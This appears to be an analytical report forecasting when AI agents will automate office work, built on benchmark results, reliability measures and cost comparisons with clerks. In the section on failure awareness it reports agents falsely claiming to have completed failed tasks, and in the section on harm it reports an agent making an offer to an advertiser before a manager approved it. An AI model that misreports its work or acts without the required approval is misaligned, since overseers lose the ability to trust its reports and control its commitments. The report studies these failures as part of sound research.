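The first three models rank in the same order on all three tests, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 differed by six points on short tasks and by a factor of nearly three on long ones. Opus 5 breaks the pattern. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for it on OSWorld, which is no better than Opus 4.8. On OSWorld 2.0, however, it completed at least 1.5 times as many tasks as Opus 4.8, and perhaps twice as many, an improvement that the short benchmark alone would not have shown.

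From GPT-5.5 to Fable 5, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.5 on the short tasks of OSWorld and 3.8 on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Faulty short tasks may explain much of this difference. If agents can't pass a tenth of the short tasks because the checks are wrong, the two models completed 87% and 94% of the sound ones. Their odds on those tasks then rose by a factor of 2.4, closer to the 3.8 on long tasks. The one-tenth is a round figure based on Epoch AI's audit, and some faulty checks are too lenient rather than too strict. Still, once agents complete nearly all the sound tasks, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly.

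Researchers can still learn more from short tasks by grading more than the final result. Dong's benchmark, OSWorld-Pro, divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks agents' progress through them. Opus 5 scored 75.7%, almost eight points below its score for final results on OSWorld. An agent can evidently reach an acceptable result without meeting every subgoal. Missing one may be harmless in a two-minute task, but in a long task it can cause later steps to fail.

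Task length clearly matters in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model that XLANG Lab compared exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. But even the success rate on the shortest tasks is very low, so length can't be the only difficulty.

XLANG Lab makes the same point with tasks that take people less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of them were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. But these percentages fit a group of just nine tasks, in which 11.1% is a single task. The finding is plausible, but nine tasks are too few to base a forecast on.

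On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer, much as Mertens and colleagues found for written answers. For clerical work that involves several systems, the drop in success measured on OSWorld 2.0 is probably more relevant.

A delay in months is easier to use in a forecast than a difference in percentage points. On the short tasks in OSWorld, agents scored 24.5% around the end of 2024 and 45.2% in July 2025. On the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, they scored 20.6% in June 2026 and, by Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1, 41.7% at the start of September. Scores on the long tasks were therefore at least 18 months behind those on the short tasks in June and at least 13 months behind in September. If Snorkel AI's 31.4% for Opus 5 is the better figure, the September delay was still at least 17 months.

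A forecaster should therefore expect agents to reach a given success rate on workflows of an hour or two well over a year after they reach it on two-minute tasks. This estimate comes from one pair of benchmarks by the same laboratory, and it may not hold for work that takes days.

### A lasting difference or a new starting point

Each time agents have done well on one benchmark, researchers have produced another on which they do badly. One explanation is that agents lack something that office work requires and that short tests did not measure. XLANG Lab leaned towards this view in June, arguing that progress on OSWorld 2.0 would depend less on larger models or longer runs than on agents that remember the state of a task, respond to changes and repair their own mistakes.

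The opposing view is that a harder test lowers scores at first, but they then rise as quickly as before. The results since June mostly support this. On OSWorld 2.0, the odds of full completion rose by a factor of 2.8 from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1. This took little more than two months, whereas it would have taken almost seven at the rate seen on the first OSWorld. Even with the lowest figure for Opus 5, progress was no slower than on the short tasks.

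Scores on other tests of long tasks have risen just as fast. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Tabbit's table gives Fable 5.1 a score of 31.4% in September. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports 51.4% for its successor in November and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers choose which results to announce and may train their models on similar tasks. But the gains appear on several benchmarks from different organizations, so they are unlikely to all come from practice for one test.

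XLANG Lab may still have been right about what agents lacked, since newer models could have improved by keeping better track of the task and checking more of their work. Some of these weaknesses also seem fairly easy to reduce. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety improved the results by adding a second agent that reviews each product like a demanding client and sends it back for changes.

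Agents keep getting low scores on new benchmarks partly because of how researchers choose which benchmarks to release. Artificial Analysis built 52 short office tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%. Its researchers tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found no fair way that separated the best models on browser use, so they published their findings instead of a benchmark. Researchers tend to drop tests that agents pass at once, so the tests that become well known tend to be ones that agents fail. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents have stopped improving at office work.

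In 2024, agents often failed because they clicked in the wrong place. In Artificial Analysis' test, several leading models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, which suggests that agents have overcome this problem for good. To find what is still difficult for agents, researchers now have to look at what a task requires them to remember, find out or decide.

The case for a lasting difference is strongest for work that the benchmarks barely contain. OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks in which the agent must ask the user something, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects with client contact, and GDPval supplies a written request. A clerk who handles unclear requests from several people does little of what these tests measure. Rapid progress on packaged workflows justifies an earlier automation date for workflows whose information is already in files, messages and databases, such as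 most expense claims, but it doesn't show how quickly agents will learn work like the clerk's.

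## How reliable an agent must be

A 90% task completion rate isn't enough for an employer to decide whether to trust an agent with expense claims. The employer also needs to know whether the agent succeeds every time it repeats a task, whether it recognizes its own failures, and how much harm a failure does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately from average success, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

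### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each process 1,000 expense claims and get 900 right. Agent A fails at random, so each claim has a 10% chance of going wrong, and one that fails may succeed on a second attempt. Agent B gets all 100 claims in foreign currencies wrong and all 900 in the local currency right.

Both agents would get the same benchmark score, but Agent B is much easier to deploy. The office can send the 100 foreign claims to a clerk, and the agent gets the other 900 right. Agent A's 100 errors could be anywhere, so someone has to check all 1,000 claims or accept the errors.

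Agent B's advantage depends on the office recognizing the difficult claims in advance. If the agent failed because of an obscure setting in an employee's record, nobody would know which claims to hold back, and a second run would repeat the mistake. Random failures are easier to catch by repetition. The office could run every claim through agent A twice and compare the results. If its mistakes are independent and rarely identical, the two versions will differ on about 190 claims, and a clerk can check only those.

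Real agents show a milder form of this difference. On the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on nine, but Opus earned it at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. The paper recommends Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. That advice works only if they know which tasks Astra completes reliably, because Opus is slightly more likely to succeed on a task picked at random.

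### Success on every attempt

The usual measure of consistency is pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*:

pass^*k* = the average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

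C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the task counts as 0.4 in the average for *k* = 3.

A similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits users who can recognize a good result and discard the rest. In one condition of *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of the tasks, but GPT-Sol succeeded in all three runs on 25.5% and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%.

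If every task has the same success probability *p* and the attempts are independent, pass^*k* equals *p*^*k*. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, so its pass^10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the claims, so its pass^10 is 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes, so a forecaster who calculates *p*^*k* from an average score will usually underestimate how often an agent can repeat a success.

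*p*^*k* is valid in more cases when the tasks in a batch differ. If an office draws ten claims at random, both agents have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right, because each claim has a 10% chance of being in a foreign currency. Pass^*k* is therefore the better guide to work that repeats exactly, such as the same monthly report, while *p*^*k* is better for a day of varied tasks. But claims from one business trip would often share a currency, so agent B's failures would cluster in fewer batches and leave more batches without errors.

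METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded in all six of METR's runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. A 50% success rate therefore reflects mostly which tasks the agent can do, and only partly luck.

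### Shorter tasks at higher success rates

A forecaster can use METR's formula for the time horizon to calculate how long a task can be if an employer requires more than 50% success. Solving it for the task length *t* gives

*t* = *h*/2^(logit(*p*)/*β*)

For a required success rate of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. Dividing the logit by a slope *β* of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The table applies this calculation to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column shows how long the agent's horizon at the required success rate would take to reach one hour if it doubled every four months, the doubling time estimated earlier from OSWorld's scores.

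| Required success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Task length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes | None |
| 80% | 5 | 12 minutes | 9 months |
| 90% | 13 | 5 minutes | 15 months |
| 95% | 30 | 2 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | 200 | 18 seconds | 31 months |

An employer who needs 99% success on hour-long tasks would wait more than two and a half years longer than one who needs only 50%. Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2025 for the best agent of the time, which had a 50% success rate on tasks about an hour long. For 80% success, the tasks could be only around 15 minutes long, and for 99%, less than a minute.

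The 99% figures are extrapolations. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable data on how long each takes a human. The result would also depend heavily on the method. The 99% horizon would be about 1/95 of the 50% horizon if *β* were 0.7 instead of 0.6, and about 1/580 if *β* were 0.5. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which is reasonable but untested.

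Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether an agent is reliable enough either. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so testers would need about 300 straight successes to be fairly sure that an agent's rate is above 99%. The tasks themselves would also have to be nearly free of errors, and the tasks in OSWorld are not.

### Repeated trials since 2024

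In Yao and colleagues' original test, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail requests (the chance of completing the same request in all eight attempts) was below 25%. Agents have improved greatly since then. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt in the older airline, retail and telecom tests. In September 2026, Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* called a reliable customer service agent "table stakes now", but an agent at 80% would still get one request in five wrong.

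A harder banking test has replaced the older ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents while it talks to a customer. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so an agent that handles the requests in the order given fails. When the test came out in March, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and, by Sierra's figures, 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

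Consistency improved faster than average success, though Sierra also changed how the agents search the documents. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists an average score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. These averages don't show how many tasks the newer models complete on every attempt.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. Unclear instructions caused part of the inconsistency. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring program required, the agent's pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three of three attempts, rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and that of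 Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Clearer instructions could also make agents somewhat more reliable in an office, although a manager seldom knows in advance every detail that will matter.

Making the models less random did not always make them more consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words, two became more consistent and one became less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen, which didn't affect the tasks, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 by more than five points.

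The newest results are in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents over 100 simulated workdays among colleagues played by language models. The work is technically easy, but agents must know whose approval they need and what they may disclose. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of its runs. It passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary workday.

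| Test | Agent | Average success | Attempts | Success on every attempt | *p*^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 3 | 45.4% | 19% |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 35% |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 4 | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 20.6% | 2% |
| CoworkerBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 3 | 50.0% | 32% |

In every row, agents repeated their successes far more often than *p*^*k* predicts, so their failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The agents resemble agent B more than the averages suggest, but an employer can benefit only by finding out which tasks those are.

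Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose quickly. The disagreement is partly due to how they measure consistency. For each task, they calculate it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so an agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time scores lower. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for 26 of the airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency, and one with 80.8% accuracy scores 0.65. Pass^*k* is more useful for a forecast because it counts only repeated success.

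The same study found a weakness that pass^*k* does not measure. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Two managers seldom phrase a request the same way, so an office would often run into this problem.

### Whether an agent knows that it failed

Agents seldom report their failures, so a clerk cannot rely on their reports to know which tasks still need finishing. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that fully solves four of five desktop tasks. In 64 of its 71 failed runs, it claimed to have completed the task. If it also claims completion whenever it succeeds, about 18% of its claims are false, which is only slightly lower than its 20% failure rate across all tasks. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system of several computer-use agents reported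 success on 111 of its 125 failed tasks.

The rate of false claims varies by model. In the simulated workplace of *AutoBuddy* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini did nothing on 27.5% of the tasks it took on but claimed to have finished them. The next highest rate was 14.8%.

An agent can also notice its mistake and still fail the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their own error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because they learned of the error from a failed test. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Office software rarely gives feedback as clear as a failed test, though an employer could add some checks, such as a rule that an invoice's lines must add up to its total.

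An employer could also ask the agent how confident it is and have a clerk check the doubtful results. Some agents are far too confident for this to work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues report that the stated confidence of recent models matches their average success much better. But agent A could state 90% confidence on every claim, and this could match its average success exactly without helping the clerk find the claims it got wrong.

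An agent's confidence can help a clerk find its errors only if it tends to be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. Princeton measures how often an agent is more confident in a random success than in a random failure, where 50% is no better than chance. The 13 agents on its page range from 42% to 75%, and the most accurate one scores 68%. A clerk who checked only that agent's least confident results would still miss many errors.

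### How much harm a failure does

In one of CoworkerBench's tasks, the agent acts as a television programming director after a network broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs the agent tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it, which made the mistake harder to correct than a wrong entry in a draft spreadsheet.

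Errors of this kind may also decline more slowly than others. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult but 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. Giving the agents more time to reason reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's general ability poorly predicted whether it would keep information confidential. A forecaster who extends the overall trend could therefore be right about when form-filling will be automated but much too early in predicting the automation of work that involves promises to customers.

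In customer service, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern across agents, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Average success is a poor guide to such risks. If an agent misfiles 20 receipts out of 1,000 and each costs $5 to fix, the damage is $100. An agent that makes only one mistake in 1,000 tasks scores better, but if that mistake sends $5,000 to the wrong supplier, it does 50 times as much damage.

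### How often clerks make mistakes

Clerks also make mistakes, so an agent doesn't need to be perfect to replace one. The best measurements come from medical research, where staff copy paper forms into databases. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, which combines results from 84 papers, found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person entered the data. When two people entered the same data and resolved the differences, the rate was 0.14%. Researchers also used optical scanning, even though its estimated error rate was 0.74%.

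People got 6.57% of fields wrong when they had to find the right information in a patient's medical records, which is much harder than copying a form. An agent that replaces a records clerk may therefore not need to be as accurate as one that replaces a data entry keyer.

These rates can't be compared directly with agents' scores, because one wrong field can make a whole task fail. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a tobacco survey in India in which staff made errors in 0.7% of the fields for individuals. Each record had about 162 fields, and 24% of the records contained at least one error. If the errors had been independent, 68% of the records would have contained one, so people's mistakes cluster, much as agents' failures do. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* similarly reports that staff at the site with the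 most errors got 2.12% of the fields wrong, which affected 44% of the participants.

The longest forms in WorkArena have 26 fields. A clerk who gets 0.29% of fields wrong would complete about 93% of such forms without an error if the mistakes were independent, and somewhat more if they cluster. For an agent that now completes half of these forms to reach 93%, its time horizon would have to double 4.2 times, which would take about 17 months at the rate estimated from OSWorld. Requiring 99%, a higher standard than the clerk meets, would add more than a year.

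Medical researchers also test whether clerks are accurate enough. In the diabetes study described in *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, two of 22 staff members had to repeat their certification because their accuracy was below 99.5%. Every quarter, the coordinating center re-entered a 5% sample of the forms. If more than 0.5% of the fields on any type of form were wrong, the staff compared all the paper forms of that type from that quarter with the database. The overall error rate was 0.1%. An employer could test an agent the same way, but a random sample may miss a rare and expensive mistake.

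For work that requires judgment, CoworkerBench compares agents directly with 54 professionals who did the same simulated workdays. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The professionals worked in invented organizations, so people who know their colleagues and their firm's habits would probably make fewer mistakes of discretion. Still, an agent's low score for discretion is weak evidence that a typical newcomer would do better.

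## When an agent costs less than a clerk

Whether an agent saves an employer money depends on how often it makes mistakes, what they cost to find and fix, and what the agent costs to run. The employer therefore has to compare the agent's cost per accepted result with the clerk's.

### The cost of one accepted result

Suppose a clerk checks everything the agent produces and redoes whatever is wrong. The average cost of an accepted result is then

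*C* = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*

The agent is cheaper than the clerk when its success rate *p* is above (*a* + *v*)/*h*, where *a* is the cost of one agent run, *v* is the cost of a check, and *h* is the cost of having a clerk do the task.

If running the agent costs $1, having a clerk check the result costs $3, and having the clerk do the task costs $10 (invented figures), the agent breaks even at a success rate of 40%, assuming the clerk redoes the failures. At 80%, each task costs an average of $6, made up of $1 for the run, $3 for the check and $2 for redoing failures. Of that, $5 pays for the clerk's time, so the agent replaces only half of the clerk's work on this task.

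The employer could also skip the check. If each uncaught failure costs $100, a result costs *a* + (1 − *p*) × $100. At a success rate of 80%, that is $21, more than twice the clerk's cost. The agent is cheaper than the clerk only at success rates above 91%.

| Success rate | Cost with a check | Cost without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $10.00 | $61.00 |
| 80% | $6.00 | $21.00 |
| 91% | $4.90 | $10.00 |
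| 95% | $4.50 | $6.00 |
| 97% | $4.30 | $4.00 |
| 99% | $4.10 | $2.00 |

The clerk is the cheapest choice when the agent's success rate is below 40%, the agent with a check is cheapest from there to about 97%, and the agent alone is cheapest above that. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which mathematically models a worker's decisions about how much to delegate and check, also predicts abrupt switches between these three arrangements after small changes in ability. An agent's success rate could therefore rise for a year with little visible effect on an office, and then a few more percentage points could remove the need for checking.

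The formula rests on several simplifications:

- **The check catches every failure.** If it catches only 90% and each missed failure costs $100, a result costs $7.80 at a success rate of 80%, and the break-even rate rises from 40% to 68%.
- **The clerk makes no mistakes.** If 2% of the clerk's results contain an uncaught $100 error, the clerk really costs $12 per task. An unchecked agent then breaks even at 89% instead of 91%.
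- **A failed result is worthless.** In practice, a clerk can often correct one wrong amount in much less time than the whole task takes, which lowers the cost.
- **Nobody can predict the failures.** Agent B from the earlier example fails only on the 10% of claims in foreign currencies, so the office can send those to a clerk and skip the checks, for an average of $1.90 per claim. Agent A fails just as often but at random, and checking all its claims would bring the average to $5.

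The office could also send a failed result back to the agent instead of to the clerk. If the attempts were independent and someone checked each one, the average cost would be (*a* + *v*)/*p*, or $5 at a success rate of 80%. But agents often repeat their mistakes, so retries would save less than the formula predicts. When Artificial Analysis tested four models on short office tasks, between 29% and 54% of the points each model lost were on items it got wrong in every attempt.

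### How long checking takes

*GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's test of professional documents, uses the same formula. It adds the costs of the model, an expert's review, and redoing the task when the model's version isn't good enough. Including review and rework reduced the savings considerably.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines these results in terms of time. Grading a document took 27% as long as producing one by hand, so even a model that finished instantly could make an expert at most 3.7 times as fast. If GPT-5 tried each document once and the expert fully redid every failure, the expert was only 1.12 times as fast. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the speed-up could be as high as 3.56 times. OpenAI's announcement gave a speed-up of 100 times, which counts only the model's working time.

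Better models have probably raised the lower figure. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons. If it works as fast as GPT-5 did and employers accept all the documents that met that standard, experts would finish about 2.2 times as fast as they would without it, even if they redid every failure from scratch. If every document were acceptable, they would finish about 3.6 times as fast, and only quicker checking could raise that further.

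The 27% is an uncertain guide to office work. The graders were comparing two documents, while a clerk who checks an invoice may only need to compare a few numbers. But checking an expense claim properly could mean reopening every receipt. *GDPval* also assumes that reviewers never miss an error.

*Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) that directly measured how long people took to write. People who used AI took 40% less time, which made them about 1.7 times as fast, and got grades 18% higher.

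### What 100 office tasks cost

In July 2026, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu released an office benchmark with a price on each task, described in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. Its 100 tasks come from office workers' requests for documents, spreadsheets and slides, of the kind a manager might give to an assistant or intern. The tasks take people an average of 2.32 hours each.

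A program scores the finished files. A file that won't open or isn't usable scores zero. Otherwise, the agent earns points for meeting the task's requirements and loses points for unwanted changes.

| | Score | Cost per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.79 | $6.86 | 2.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | $1.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | $0.22 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | $0.77 | 0.39 |
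| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | $0.61 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | $1.76 | 2.28 |

All five models were cheaper and faster than people, although MiniMax M3 saved only about three minutes per task. Qwen3.7-Plus scored almost as high as GLM-5.2 for about a seventh of the cost. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the ten-point gap between GLM-5.2 and people doesn't show how far the leading agents are from human quality.

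The scores are averages of points, so they can't be used as the success rate *p* in the formula. At least two people did each task, and the human score uses the best result. Even so, 29% of those best results scored zero, compared with 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 51% for MiniMax M3. The checks are probably stricter than many managers would be.

The cost of human work is based on the Chinese market. Zhou and colleagues had prices for about 20% of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The average of $6.86 per task works out at just under $3 an hour. A general office clerk in the United States earns $21.64 an hour, and adding benefits at the ratio in *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) brings the employer's cost to about $31. At $31 an hour, the average task would cost about $73.

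The success rate an agent needs to break even depends on wages. If a check takes 27% as long as the task, GLM-5.2 would need to succeed on 49% of the tasks at Chinese wages, but only 29% at American wages. In the United States, the check would cost almost $20 and the agent's run $1.48, so a cheaper model would hardly change the break-even rate.

### Why long tasks on the screen cost more

Running an agent costs much more on the long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*. The median task takes 1.6 hours, which would cost about $50 at an American clerk's rate. The table gives each agent's cost per run and the success rate at which it would break even, again assuming that a check takes 27% of the clerk's time. The figures for Simular's agent, Sai, come from a later entry on Steel.dev.

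| Agent | Full completion | Cost per run | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | 78% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | $15.70 | 58% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | 32% |

None of these agents came close to breaking even, and Opus 4.8 would have cost more than the clerk even if it had never failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because it uses their average cost, which a few very long tasks may have raised, but the median human time. Many of the tasks also require specialists, who earn more than clerks, and an employer might accept some results that failed a check.

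Completion rates rose with token use, but the gain per token shrank. GPT-5.5 reached about 14% with 37,000 output tokens per task, Opus 4.7 reached 18.2% with 150,000, and Opus 4.8 reached about 20.5% with 225,000. The first 14 percentage points took fewer than 3,000 tokens per task each, while each point after that took roughly 30,000. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token use, because the models come from different companies, and allowing GPT-5.5 more steps did not raise its score.

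For ordinary office work, Opus 4.8's improvement over Opus 4.7 did not justify the extra cost. It cost $38.80 more per task, and its completion rate was 2.4 percentage points higher. If a clerk's rework costs $50 per failed task, the higher completion rate would save an average of about $1.20 per task. Opus 4.8 would be worth the extra cost only if each failure it prevented would have cost around $1,600, as an uncaught payment error might.

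The number of output tokens is also a poor predictor of cost. GPT-5.5 produced a quarter as many as Opus 4.7 but cost three quarters as much. Even at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5's output would have cost less than $2. Most of GPT-5.5's $25.50 total was therefore probably for input, which includes the screenshots and the record of earlier steps that the model has to read again.

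Agents can avoid much of this expense by using code to work on files directly instead of going through a browser. In Artificial Analysis' test, an attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.09 with code. For Claude Opus 5.5, the costs were $2.90 and $0.94. The top models also scored two to three points higher with code. On longer banking tasks, using code reduced Terra's cost by about 80%.

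Writing code can also improve an agent's work on long tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of an agent built on Kimi K2.6. It scored 14.41 when it could only write code, 13.77 when it could also use the screen, and 0.78 with the screen alone. On the shorter office tasks in the first OSWorld, the version that could do both did best. An office can't get these gains from code if its software works only through a web page.

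### Falling prices and longer tasks

The cost of a given level of ability can fall quickly. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0 at a cost of $72.40 per task. Simular later reported a higher completion rate at less than a quarter of that cost. The two results don't measure the decline precisely, because Simular helped create the benchmark and ran the test itself, and the benchmark changed in August. Two results are also too few to give a yearly rate.

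Prices also differ widely between models of similar ability. Terra and Opus 5.5 scored the same on Artificial Analysis' office tasks, but Opus cost $2.90 in the browser, 17 times as much as Terra. That is still less than the cost of six minutes of an American clerk's time. A forecast based on the price of the best-known model could predict that agents will become affordable later than they actually will.

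The cost per task can rise even as token prices fall, because employers can give agents longer tasks. Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 for agents on the original OSWorld. If every step adds the same amount of text and the model rereads everything each time, ten times as many steps require about a hundred times as much reading. Developers can reduce this by having the agent keep notes or by storing text the model has already processed, for which OpenAI charges separate rates. Paying a person to do the work also costs more, since the longer tasks take people much more time.

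As prices fall, the agent's run makes up less of the total cost of a result. In the example with the $10 clerk, if the agent succeeds 80% of the time, cutting the price of a run from $1 to 10 cents lowers the cost of a result only from $6 to $5.10. For Simular's agent on OSWorld 2.0, the success rate is already a larger obstacle than the price. If its cost stayed at $15.70 and its odds of success improved at the rate estimated from the first OSWorld, its success rate would take eight or nine months to rise from 28% to 58%, where it breaks even.

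### When speed is worth paying for

Agents are now often faster than people on long tasks, too. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 and had a lower partial score. People take a median of 96 minutes on the full benchmark. On Artificial Analysis' short tasks, Astra needed 1.5 minutes and Opus 5.5 needed 7.8, while the cheaper model MiMo-V2.6-Pro needed an hour. Those times include only the time the model takes to produce its output, so the real waits are longer.

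A faster agent saves money only if someone is waiting for it. OpenAI offers a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast at twice the price. On a 40-minute task, it could save 20 minutes, or about $10 of an idle clerk's time, so it would be worth using if the normal run costs less than $10. If the clerk can do other work while waiting, or the agent runs overnight, the employer has little reason to pay extra. A customer on the telephone can't wait 40 minutes, so a slow agent may be useless for that work, however little it costs.

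### Set-up costs and the case of computer vision

The employer also has to connect the agent to the office's software, write instructions, test it and maintain it. If these costs add up to *F* over the agent's life and it produces *N* accepted results, each result costs an extra *F*/*N*. A large company can spread the expense over many more results than a small one.

Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of computer vision, AI that interprets images, with the pay of workers doing the same tasks. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision could in principle do, such as checking that a tray contains the required items. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building and running one for five years.

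"Beyond AI Exposure" found that only 23% of the pay for visual tasks goes to work that businesses could save money by automating. In one example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, but the standard estimate was $1.765 million to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share worth automating rose only to 49%.

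Falling costs would change the result slowly. If systems became 50% cheaper every year, half of the vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026. At 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. But if one system could serve the whole country, 88% would have been worth automating at the original costs.

Those figures are calculations, not records of what firms did. Svanberg and colleagues' measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020. The best earlier measure explained 10.7%, so this is weak evidence that accounting for costs improves predictions.

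In a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) also considered automating only part of a task. Automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks when each firm built its own system, with 8.4 points coming from partial automation, and for 96.7% when firms in the same industry group shared a system. The two papers estimate the cost of accuracy differently, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that computer vision became less attractive.

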